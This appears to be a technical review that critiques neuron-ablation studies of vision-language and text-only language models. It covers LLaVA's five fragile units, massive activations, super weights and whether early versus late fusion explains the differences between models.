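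Gemma-3-12B's image encoder may explain this. The researchers ranked the rows using only text, which doesn't activate the encoder. If they included the encoder's rows in the ranking, those rows would have zero activation, and removing them would not affect a test on text. The same selector could therefore remove the units that a vision-language model needs to process images.

A comparison between two architectures has the same problem. If a selector finds five critical units in one model and none in another, the second model may be more distributed, or the selector may work less well on it. Running several selectors on both models, each with a layer-matched control, would help tell these explanations apart.

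### Different units with the same effect

Eswar and colleagues claim that a good selector's top rows are sufficient and specific, but not that they are necessary. They use "sufficient" to mean that zeroing the rows is enough to produce the effect, not that the rows can perform the task on their own, and "specific" to mean that zeroing random rows in the same layers does not produce it.

They avoid claiming that the identified units are necessary because LRP and IG produced the same change in behaviour through largely different rows. Only 3% to 6% of all the rows chosen by either method were chosen by both. Yavuz similarly found, on a smaller scale, that two groups with no neuron in common could each change a model's answer.

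If ablating five selected units breaks a model, many other sets of five may break it too. An experimenter can look for them by excluding the first set from the ranking and running the selector again.

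## Five units in LLaVA, half a layer in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL

The most direct evidence for the claim about fusion comes from ablations of three open vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when people can trust such a model's answers. It finds almost no correlation between correctness and how tightly the model's attention focuses on the relevant part of the picture (0.001 and −0.012 on two measures), although many assume that tight focus indicates a reliable answer. Agreement among ten sampled answers was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.429, and the best signal from a single run came from probes on the model's hidden states.

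They then ablated the units that a probe had picked out. Zeroing five lowered LLaVA's accuracy, while zeroing about half of a layer's units barely affected PaliGemma or Qwen2-VL. They concluded that late-fusion models such as LLaVA rely on "localized, fragile late-stage bottlenecks", while early-fusion models spread the same function widely. They therefore recommended early fusion to developers who want robust models. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues draw the same contrast in a second write-up of the experiments, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*.

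### A probe for right answers

Mann and colleagues marked each of a model's answers right or wrong, then trained a logistic regression to predict the mark from the activations *x* at one layer:

P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ βᵢxᵢ))

Training the probe minimises the prediction error plus a penalty of λ × Σ|βᵢ|, with λ = 0.1. The penalty makes the probe sparse by pushing most of the weights β to exactly zero. In LLaVA's last layer, roughly 200 to 250 of the 4,096 units (about 5% to 6%) had nonzero weights. The experimenters ablated the five that predicted correctness best.

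They call these units neurons, but the layer sizes they give (4,096 for LLaVA, 2,048 for PaliGemma and 3,584 for Qwen2-VL) are the widths of the residual streams, so the units are hidden dimensions.

The probe predicts whether an answer is right, not what the answer is. A unit that tracks how hard a question is would therefore be a good predictor even if the model never used it to answer. Of the four LLaVA units that Mann and colleagues name, unit 1512 is 27.2 higher on average when the answer is right, while units 1360, 3839 and 2660 are about 3 higher when it is wrong. If those three units helped cause the errors, zeroing them should raise accuracy.

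The probes also worked less well on PaliGemma, where the best hidden-state probe had an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of only 0.738, compared with 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL. If ablating PaliGemma's top-ranked units has no effect, one possible reason is that the probe was worse at selecting units.

### The two sets of results

In LLaVA, Mann and colleagues zeroed units in layer 31 and tested the model on 200 questions.

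| Units zeroed in LLaVA-1.5, layer 31 | All questions | Object identification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% | – |
| Unit 1512 alone | 54.5% | 100.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 pp |
| Top 5 from the probe | 52.5% | 91.7% | −2.0 / −8.3 pp |
| 5 random units | 54.5% | 100.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 pp |

None of the top five units had any effect on its own. Clamping a unit, which means holding it at an extreme value (here +100 or −100), also left accuracy unchanged. The paper's interpretation is that a small group of units works together.

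The tests on PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL used 100 questions and much larger ablations. The ablation in the last row removed the output of a whole feed-forward block at every token.

| Model and layer | Ablation | Accuracy | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, layer 15 | None | 97.0% | – |
| | Top 10 from the probe | 96.3% | −0.7 pp |
| | 500 random units (24%) | 97.0% | 0.0 pp |
| | 1,000 random units (49%) | 96.0% | −1.0 pp |
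| Qwen2-VL, layer 25 | None | 55.0% | – |
| | 500 random units (14%) | 58.0% | +3.0 pp |
| | 1,000 random units (28%) | 56.0% | +1.0 pp |
| | 2,000 random units (56%) | 57.0% | +2.0 pp |
| | Feed-forward block removed | 65.0% or 60.0%, depending on the write-up | +5.0 pp |

They also ablated the top ten units in Qwen2-VL and report a change of less than 0.7 points.

### Why LLaVA might be different

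Mann and colleagues support their explanation with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word scores, as if the model stopped there. At each layer, they measured the margin between the scores of the right word and the highest-scoring wrong one.

LLaVA's margin varies little through layers 0 to 16. Layer 19 raises it by 0.53, and layers 21 to 28 mostly lower it, by between 0.85 and 2.27, mainly through attention. Layer 30 then adds 2.61 and layer 31 adds 9.20. The feed-forward block accounts for 72% of layer 31's increase. LLaVA's image tokens change little between layers 5 and 28, then change sharply in the last three layers.

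On this account, LLaVA forms its answer so late that the remaining layers cannot make up for an ablation. PaliGemma combines image and text earlier, and Qwen2-VL attends to the image again at layers 17 and 25, so later layers in both models can make up for what an ablation removes.

The late jump in LLaVA is a real pattern, but the measurements don't divide the three models in the way the explanation needs.

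| | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 0 to 31 | 0 to 17 | 0 to 27 |
| Layer where right and wrong answers differ most | 24 | 14 | 27 |
| Layer where the margin peaks | 31 | 14 | 27 |
| Layer ablated | 31 | 15 | 25 |
| Layers left after the ablation | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PaliGemma's layer 14 comes late in the model despite its low number. It is the 15th of 18 layers, 83% of the way through, while LLaVA's layer 24 is 78% of the way through. The margin peaks in the last layer in both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, so on this evidence PaliGemma is the exception.

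A jump at one layer also doesn't show how many units produce it. LLaVA's computation could be concentrated in its final layer and still involve thousands of units there.

Mann and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the effect in LLaVA as moderate and the five units as contributors to reliability, not its sole cause. They studied only three mid-sized open models, and they recommend follow-up patching experiments.

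### Four answers out of 200

LLaVA's accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% (109 correct answers) to 52.5% (105), a net loss of four correct answers.

A sign test shows how surprising that is. It looks only at the questions where the ablation changed the outcome, and asks how often chance alone would split them so unevenly between losses and gains. The result is most significant if exactly four outcomes changed, all from right to wrong:

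p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

Any other way of losing a net four answers gives a higher p-value. With seven losses and three gains, for example, p is 0.34. So the drop can't be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The object-identification result may be weaker evidence, although it looks stronger. A fall from 100% to 91.7% could be one error in 12 questions, or two in 24. A category that starts at 100% cannot improve, so any random change in its answers will look like damage. It is also the category with the strongest effect, and picking out the worst-hit category exaggerates the damage, as with the 365 kinds of scene.

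The second table has problems of its own:

- A score on 100 questions has to be a whole percentage, so PaliGemma's 96.3% must come from a different number of questions. It would fit 289 right answers out of 300, for example from three runs, but then the comparison with 97.0% is not between the same sets of answers.
- Mann and colleagues state that the changes in Qwen2-VL stay within 2 points either way, yet their table includes changes of +3.0 and +5.0.
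- One write-up gives an accuracy of 65.0% without the feed-forward block, which would be a gain of 10 points, not 5. The other gives 60.0%, which fits.

They attribute the gain of 5 points to variation between validation splits. If changing the questions can move accuracy by that much, the experiment can't establish a bound of 2 points. Suppose an ablation improved five of the 100 outcomes and worsened five others. The measured change would be zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so a true drop three times the size of LLaVA's could go unnoticed.

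A figure caption in the second write-up also gives an average accuracy drop of 30.1% from ablating single units in LLaVA, but the results table shows no drop from single units.

### Accuracy that has nowhere to fall

An ablation can't push accuracy much below what a model would get by guessing, so the largest drop one can expect to see is

largest drop = intact accuracy − chance accuracy

The main benchmark in this work, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. If the 100 questions were of this kind, chance accuracy would be 50%, and Qwen2-VL could fall only 5 points before reaching it. Someone guessing at random would score 55 or more about 18% of the time. An ablation could then remove all the model's information about the picture and leave its accuracy almost unchanged.

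If the questions were open-ended, chance accuracy would be close to zero, so 55% would reflect a real ability and the lack of a drop would mean much more. Elsewhere, Mann and colleagues report an accuracy of only 28.8% for Qwen2-VL. That figure probably includes open-ended questions, or else the scoring rejected many of the model's answers.

The same problem could affect LLaVA. If 12 of its 200 questions were about object identification and it got all 12 right, then it got 97 of the other 188 right. That is 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on two-way questions.

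PaliGemma's score could fall a long way from 97%, but a score that high suggests that the questions were easy for it, so ablation may have shrunk its margins without changing any answers. Mann and colleagues had already measured margins at each layer and could have compared them before and after each ablation.

### Different tests for different models

The "five units" and "half a layer" results come from different kinds of ablation. Nobody ran the large random ablation on LLaVA, so it is unknown whether LLaVA would also keep working without 2,000 of its 4,096 dimensions.

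There is a reason to think that it might. At the end of a transformer, the margin is a sum of contributions from all the hidden dimensions:

margin = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If many dimensions contribute to the right answer's margin, removing a random half of them removes about half of the margin, and the right answer still scores highest. In a model with 2,048 dimensions and a margin of 10, removing 1,000 at random would leave a margin of about 5. The final normalisation would rescale every word's score by the same factor, so their order would not change. This reasoning holds only roughly for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, where two layers follow the ablation, but it applies to any model that spreads its answer over many dimensions, which a late-fusion model can also do.

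The large random ablation is still informative about PaliGemma. If that model needed each of five particular dimensions at layer 15, a random set of 1,000 would miss all five only about 3.5% of the time. If it needed just one, the set would miss it 51% of the time, so a single random draw is weak evidence about that case.

The choice of layer also matters, because self-repair needs later layers and LLaVA had none after layer 31. If the experimenters zeroed the layer's output, where they read the hidden states, only the final normalisation and the conversion to word scores followed.

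They also ablated the same five units at layers 10, 17, 21, 27, 29 and 31. One write-up says accuracy changed by less than 1% at every layer, which conflicts with the drop of 2.0 points at layer 31. The other says the units were ablated one at a time, which removes the conflict. If all five were ablated together, LLaVA was about as robust as the other two models when there were layers after the ablated one.

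The random control in LLaVA is also weak, because it matches the selected units in number but not in activation size. Five random dimensions out of 4,096 will mostly have ordinary activations, while unit 1512's activation differs by 27 between right and wrong answers, so it probably takes large values.

Even a well-measured difference would be hard to attribute to fusion. The models differ in size, depth, language model and training data, and LLaVA answered a different number of questions from the other two. Dependence on a few neurons also doesn't require images, since one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict in the text-only models that judged whether statements were true or false.

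### All three models have a separately trained encoder

Mann and colleagues call PaliGemma an early-fusion model and describe Qwen2-VL as natively multimodal. The developers' own papers describe something else.

In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) connected two existing models, the SigLIP image encoder and the Gemma-2B language model, with a single linear layer. They count the separate training of those two models as "Stage0" of PaliGemma's training. They then trained the whole model together on a billion examples.

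Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built *Qwen2-VL* from the Qwen2 language model and an image encoder with 675 million parameters, taken from a model called DFN. A small network between them merges each block of four neighbouring image tokens into one. They first trained only the encoder, then the whole model, and finally only the language model.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
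| Image encoder | CLIP | SigLIP | Encoder from DFN |
| Connection | Two-layer network | One linear layer | Network that merges four tokens |
| Language model | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-2B | Qwen2 |
| Encoder during joint training | Frozen | Trained | Trained, then frozen |

All three are therefore late-fusion models in the sense used here. Shukor and colleagues also cite PaliGemma as an example of joining separately trained parts. The experiments include no early-fusion model, so they can't show how early fusion affects concentration.

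Other definitions don't justify the labels. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses "late fusion" for joining a pretrained language model to a pretrained image encoder, and gives Qwen3-VL, a later model in the Qwen series, as an example. Every model in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) has an image encoder. That paper uses "early fusion" for training on images from the first step and "late fusion" for adding images after training on text. All three models that Mann and colleagues tested began with a language model trained on text, so they would count as late fusion.

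*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating them. It places LLaVA under late fusion and Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL, under a middle category for models that feed the output of separate encoders into a joint backbone. It reserves "early fusion" for models such as Chameleon, which turn every kind of input into tokens for a single transformer.

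The three models differ in ways that could affect ablation results. PaliGemma lets image tokens attend to the question, so the language model can process the same picture differently for different questions. In LLaVA, image tokens that come before the question can't attend to it. LLaVA's encoder also stayed frozen, while the encoders of the other two were trained together with a language model. Either difference might change where in the model the processing happens, but these experiments can't separate their effects from those of the models' other differences.

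### A comparison that would isolate fusion

Testing the claim properly requires models that differ only in how they handle images. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* but did not ablate units in them.

They point out that a typical image encoder combines three design choices: it is trained separately, it has parameters that only images use, and it processes the image before image and text are combined. They varied these one at a time and kept the language-model architecture, data sources and total computation the same, including any used to train an encoder beforehand.

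The table shows some of the paper's results with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over benchmarks of text tasks and questions about images.

| Design | Extra parameters | Image questions | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch with the language model | 0.4 billion, images only | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| No encoder | None | 39.0% | 50.7% |
| No encoder, wider language model | 0.4 billion, shared | 38.6% | 51.3% |
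| Image-only feed-forward parts in the first eight layers | 0.4 billion, images only | 45.0% | 50.4% |

An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computation, so separate training brought little benefit. Parameters reserved for images did help, and they worked just as well in the language model's first eight layers as in a separate encoder. They did not help in the last eight layers (35.1%).

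This conflicts with the finding by Shukor and colleagues that models without an encoder do about as well. Brown and colleagues suggest that the encoder's learning rate in the earlier study may have been too low, and that averaging prediction error over text, captions and mixed documents may have hidden a weakness on images.

They also measured where image tokens change most. Without an encoder, the tokens kept changing through shared layers 4 to 13, whereas with image-only parts in the first eight layers, most of the change happened in those eight. An ablation at layer 10 could therefore interrupt image processing in the first design but come after most of it in the second, so testing only one layer would be misleading.

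With models like these, a fair test could work as follows:

1. Train several copies of each design from different random starts.
2. Compare a pretrained encoder with one trained from scratch to isolate separate training. Compare the encoder trained from scratch with image-only parts inside the language model to isolate where image processing happens. Compare those image-only parts with the design that has no encoder to isolate the effect of reserving parameters for images.
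3. Ablate units at every layer, including the encoder's, in sets that grow from one unit to half the layer.
4. Choose the units with several selectors, using separate questions, and compare each set with at least 20 random sets from the same layer with similar activation sizes.
5. Use both zero and mean ablation, and measure the margin as well as accuracy, on questions with a known chance level.

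The models without an encoder answer fewer image questions correctly, and a weaker model may have smaller margins and so look more fragile. One solution is to compare the models only on questions they all answer correctly with similar margins. Another is to train the models without an encoder for longer. Brown and colleagues estimate that these models need about three times the computation to catch up, so models matched in accuracy this way would no longer be matched in computation.

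The test also needs more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net drop *d* at the usual significance level, when the ablation changes a fraction *f* of the outcomes, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 7.84 × f / d²

Detecting a 2-point drop when 6% of outcomes change takes about 1,200 questions. Detecting a 2-point difference between two models' drops takes about twice as many. Mann and colleagues used 1,000 POPE questions elsewhere in their work, but only 200 and 100 for the ablations.

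An experiment without any training could check the reported contrast. It would zero half of LLaVA's dimensions at layer 29, which leaves two layers after it, as in the other models, and zero the top five units in the final layers of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, using the same questions for all three. If LLaVA kept working and the others lost a few answers, the contrast would disappear. If the contrast held up, early fusion still could not be the cause, since none of the three models uses it.

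## Four neurons that stop LLaVA from writing

Zeroing the five units that a probe selected in LLaVA-1.5 reduced its correct answers by a net four out of 200. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, an ICML workshop paper, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) masked a different set of four units in the same model and got meaningless output for every kind of picture they tried, and for text-only prompts. InstructBLIP, another late-fusion model, did not collapse until they had masked at least a thousand units.

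### Masking until the model breaks

To rank the units, Lu and colleagues gave each one this score:

score = average over images of ( |∂L/∂a|^α × |a| )

Here *a* is the unit's activation, and ∂L/∂a is the gradient, which estimates how much the prediction error *L* changes when *a* changes slightly. The exponent α sets how much the gradient affects the score. Lu and colleagues used α = 0 for LLaVA, so that only the size of the activation matters, and α = 1 for InstructBLIP, which multiplies the activation by the gradient.

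They computed the scores on 300 images of each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, trains and cups, and asked the model to describe the object. Then they masked units from the top of the ranking down, adding one at a time in LLaVA and 100 at a time in InstructBLIP. After each step they tested the model on 100 other images. A model had collapsed at the first step that met both of these conditions:

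- Its perplexity was at least ten times higher than at the step before.
- Its CLIP score was 22 or lower. CLIP is a separate model that rates how well a text matches a picture. Descriptions from the intact models scored between 28 and 33, and randomly paired texts and pictures score about 15 to 22.

In the language model, they masked either neurons at the gate projection or single dimensions of a feed-forward block's output at the down projection. They call both "neurons".

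They also masked the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model. In LLaVA this connector is a small network called the projector. In InstructBLIP it is the Q-Former, a transformer that uses learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output. Masking these parts never produced the jump in perplexity, so for them the table gives the number of masked units that lowered the CLIP score to about 22.

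| Units masked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, down projection | 4 (0.003%) | 1,000 to 14,400 (0.8% to 11%) | Meaningless output |
| Language model, gate projection | 5 (0.001%) | 1,200 to 10,600 (0.3% to 3%) | Meaningless output |
| Connector | 2,500 to 4,000 (61% to 97%) | 30 to 150 (0.33% to 1.63%) | Fluent text that doesn't fit the picture |
| Image encoder | 17,500 to 30,000 (17% to 30%) | 20,000 to 62,500 (8% to 26%) | Fluent text that doesn't fit the picture |

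LLaVA's four down-projection units were the same for all ten kinds of object, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 (layers are numbered 0 to 31). Masking them raised perplexity from 2–3.3 to 10,800–22,100. The five gate neurons were also the same for all ten, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30.

LLaVA's output got worse before it collapsed. On pictures of cars, the CLIP score fell from 31 to 21 as the first four gate neurons were ablated, while perplexity stayed flat. Ablating the fifth caused the collapse. InstructBLIP declined in the same way over 1,200 neurons, but stray, unintelligible words appeared in its output well before it collapsed, so its higher threshold doesn't mean that it wrote normally up to that point.

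Lu and colleagues report that masking equal numbers of random units had a negligible effect. So masking just any four units does not stop LLaVA from writing, but the random sets matched the chosen ones only in number, not in activation size.

The paper is inconsistent about which mask makes LLaVA return empty answers after the collapse. In the text, it is the down-projection mask, but in the results table it is the gate mask. The table is more likely to be right, because it includes CLIP scores for the down-projection mask, and CLIP cannot score an empty answer.

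On the image side, InstructBLIP was easier to disrupt than LLaVA. Masking 30 to 150 units of its Q-Former, under 2% of the total, was enough to make it describe the wrong thing, while LLaVA's projector had to lose most of its units. LLaVA therefore looks more concentrated than InstructBLIP when only the language model is tested, but less concentrated when only the connector is.

### Two models called Vicuna-7B

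Both models join a separately trained image encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B, so late fusion alone can't explain why one breaks after four units are ablated and the other after a thousand.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna, but in different versions. LLaVA-1.5 uses version 1.5, which is built on Llama 2. InstructBLIP came out in May 2023, before Llama 2, and uses version 1.1, which is built on the first LLaMA. The two language models have the same layout but come from different training runs, so they could depend on different units.

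The methods for selecting neurons also differ. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and a small change to a very large activation does almost nothing, even if setting it to zero would severely damage the model's output. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) confirmed part of this in a small language model, where the gradient at the token with the largest activations shrank in inverse proportion to the overall size of the token's vector. Multiplying by the gradient could therefore lower units with very large activations in InstructBLIP's ranking.

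Results from text-only models support this worry. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked units by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then masked units starting with the highest-ranked. All 21 language models they tested collapsed after they had masked between 3 and 45 units, mostly in the down projection. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, masking 3 to 7 units was enough, yet masking the top 1,000 units by gradient did only modest damage. Ranking by activation size also missed the critical units in those models, so the score that worked for LLaVA isn't dependable either.

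InstructBLIP may also have a handful of indispensable neurons that its ranking placed too low. Running each model with the other's value of α would be an easy way to check, but Lu and colleagues did not report doing so. They do acknowledge that their method finds a set of neurons large enough to cause collapse, not necessarily the smallest one.

### Massive activations and super weights

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how a few activations can have such a large effect. The paper defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in hidden dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the opening token and the first full stop or line break. In one example, the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2.

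Sun and colleagues changed these activations at the layer where they first appear:

| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model can't work without the massive ones, but they carry almost no information about the input. The constant in the earlier capital-city experiment behaved the same way, on a far smaller scale.

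The damage spreads through attention. An attention head's weights over the tokens must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Once massive activations have formed, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Attending to them is close to doing nothing, because they contribute little to the head's output.

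In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B adds to the opening token. The massive activation then never formed, and the share of attention heads using that token as a sink in the affected layers fell from 85–100% to zero. Their attention went to other tokens instead across these layers, whatever the text was about.

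Normalisation makes the damage worse. Suppose a token's vector of 4,096 numbers includes the massive values 2,557 and −1,507, their averages in LLaMA2-7B. The root mean square of the vector is about 46, so normalisation shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. If the massive values vanish and the rest have a root mean square of 0.5, the same 0.2 becomes 0.4, about a hundred times larger. Every later layer then receives a vector at this token that is very different from those it received in training.

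A massive activation can depend on a single weight. Each weight in the down projection connects one neuron to one hidden dimension, and a super weight is one whose removal wrecks the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed super weights that earlier researchers had located by following activation spikes. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-3-8B reduced each model's accuracy from about 80% to about 25% on a test with four answer options, which is no better than guessing.

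Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, which had no effect. The result shows that size is a poor way to look for super weights, but leaves open whether those five models have any. The researchers take it as a sign that super weights are not universal, but they had also changed how they chose the weights, and they acknowledge that a large weight is not necessarily a super weight.

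### Whether LLaVA's four units are of this kind

These units are probably among the known massive dimensions, but nobody has shown it. Lu and colleagues do not give the units' positions within the layers, so readers can't check.

Several findings fit this explanation. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B has its massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as LLaMA2-7B, so training on pictures did not move them. The layers also match. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of the second layer and stay almost constant until the thirtieth. Counting from zero, they appear in layer 1 and start to disappear in layer 30. Two dimensions in each of these two layers make four units. On this reading, the pair in layer 1 writes the massive values, and the pair in layer 30 cancels them by adding large values of the opposite sign. Both pairs would then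 rank at the top by activation size, provided that the measurements covered the opening token.

If this reading is right, masking only the two units in layer 1 should break LLaVA, because zeroing the massive activations where they first appear was enough to break LLaMA2-7B.

Replacing the four units with constants would be a more direct test, but each token position needs its own constant. If a unit adds 2,500 at the opening token and almost nothing at the other 599, its average is about 4, and using that average everywhere would remove the massive activation almost as completely as zeroing does. If the same correct constants restored LLaVA's descriptions of dogs, trains and cups, the units could not be supplying information about what is in the picture.

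Qin and colleagues say they ruled out outliers of this sort as an explanation for their critical units, because the collapse looks the same at three levels of numerical precision. This shows that rounding errors don't cause the collapse, but it would also look the same at all three levels if the units carried massive activations.

These units seem to come from the underlying language model rather than from fusion. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, studied 25 vision-language models, all made by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. All the underlying language models already had massive activations, and the combined models inherited them in the same dimensions. In ten of the 25, some image tokens also developed massive activations.

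When Ngnawé and colleagues prevented these extra activations from forming but left those at the text token intact, the outputs of eight of the ten models stayed essentially the same. So a large activation isn't necessarily indispensable.

### One channel in LLaDA, several in Llama

LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are text-only models with nearly identical architectures. Llama writes from left to right, while LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed from each model the hidden dimension, or channel, with the largest activations, then tested both models on a small set of school maths problems.

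| Model | Channel removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 3848 | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 291 | 83% | 79% |

When asked what 16 glasses would cost, the damaged LLaDA repeatedly wrote "buy". Its channel is large at every token through the first half of the layers, whereas the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B occur at only one or two tokens.

Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training objective, which is reasonable because the architectures are so similar. To test this, they trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in the objective. The diffusion model showed the same redundancy between early layers as LLaDA, but neither model developed a dominant channel, perhaps because both were too small. The experiment supports their explanation of the redundancy but doesn't settle what produces channel 3848.

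The Llama result is also easy to overread. Removing one channel does little if several channels share a job, and there is good evidence that they do. Qin and colleagues tested a model that DeepSeek had made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. Masking three units raised its perplexity from 18 to 281,000. In Llama-3.2-3B they masked every subset of the four critical units:

| Masked in Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity |
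|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Any one of the four | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any three of the four | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 386,563 |

McClendon and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Pythia-410m, where removing the three main channels together weakened the attention sink about three times as much as their separate effects would suggest. So Llama-3.1-8B may be nearly as concentrated as LLaDA, but in three or four units instead of one.

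A network can be both fragile and distributed. Losing one channel destroys LLaDA, yet it tolerates general damage much better than Llama does. When Conzelmann and colleagues stored the weights at only three bits each, accuracy on the maths problems dropped by 1.8% in LLaDA and 64.7% in Llama.

### Giving the outlier somewhere else to go

If massive activations are an accident of design, a different design might eliminate them. Vemula (2026) tested one version of this idea in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. An ordinary transformer uses the residual stream both as working memory and as the source of its answer, and massive activations might be a makeshift way to keep something stable in a vector that every layer alters. Vemula split the stream into a scratch stream, which layers could write to and erase, and a protected stream, which they could only add to. By the end of training,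 the model had to produce its answer from the protected stream alone.

Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and compared designs that predicted text about equally well. In the table, relative size is the largest channel's average activation divided by the median channel's. Concentration is the size of the main channel's activation at the first token, relative to its average over all tokens.

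| Design, 290 million parameters | Relative size | Concentration on the opening token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys in attention | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Split, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Split, with a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier came back in the protected stream. It was smaller than in the standard model but more closely tied to the opening token, and penalizing writes there only strengthened that tie. The outlier also returned in the 160-million-parameter model. Vemula concludes that massive activations do something the model needs.

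The second row of the table complicates that conclusion. Normalising the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, shrank the outlier just as much and removed its link to the opening token, without making the model's predictions worse. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that models don't develop massive activations at all if their attention has learnable constants. Together, the results suggest that a model's attention needs some stable constant, and that the architecture affects whether a massive activation provides it.

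Vemula measured the outliers but did not remove them, so nobody knows whether these small models depend on them. Each design also had only one training run, which matters because runs vary. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed, and the runs' top three channels had no channel in common.

These results show that a design choice unrelated to images, such as how attention normalises its inputs, can change whether a model has a few units with enormous activations that ablation could remove. They are not direct evidence about early and late fusion.

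### A broken model and a lost ability

Removing the four units destroys LLaVA's descriptions of all ten kinds of object that Lu and colleagues tested, as well as its responses to text prompts, so the units are not specific to one kind of object. If the team had tested only dogs, they could have mistaken these for dog neurons, since removing random units made no difference. If specificity is defined as the damage to one task divided by the total damage to all tasks, equal damage to ten classes gives each class a score of 0.1.

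If ablating a unit makes the model collapse completely, the model can't run without that unit, but the unit doesn't necessarily carry the ability being tested. Lu and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence of how easily LLaVA breaks, but very weak evidence of where it recognises objects.

A low test score may not show whether a model has lost knowledge or the ability to answer in the required form. After Qin and colleagues masked seven units in Llama-3.3-70B, its accuracy on a set of four-option science questions fell from 29% to exactly 0%. A model that had only lost its knowledge of science would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so a score of zero means that the model no longer produced answers in the required form.

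Scoring the options by probability, without asking the model to write, can give a different result. Subramanian and colleagues scored OLMo-7B this way after zeroing two super weights. The ablation raised the model's perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, which would make its writing useless. But its accuracy on four-option questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so it had kept much of what it needed to choose the right answer.

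The Q-Former result is closer to a specific loss. With up to 150 of the Q-Former's units masked, InstructBLIP still wrote fluent sentences, but they no longer matched the picture. But the language model receives all its information about the picture through the Q-Former, so any damage there is bound to look like a visual loss. To show that particular units are used for counting or reading signs, for example, an experimenter would have to find that the model still describes other things in the picture correctly.

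## Neurons tied to particular tasks in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL

An experimenter has to test a damaged model on several tasks to know whether it has lost one ability or is failing generally. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same pictures, procedure and percentage of neurons for both. This makes their comparison fairer than the earlier one, which compared five units in LLaVA with half a layer in Qwen2-VL.

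### Earlier searches for specialised neurons

Earlier studies mostly looked for neurons tied to a concept or a type of picture. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, measured how much each neuron's output directly raised the score of a word such as "dog" or "church". After they edited the output weights of the "dog" neurons, LLaVA described a picture of a dog as showing a large mouse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, allowed neurons to belong to a concept to different degrees, so that a group of them could represent it together. Adjusting the activations of such groups improved question answering.

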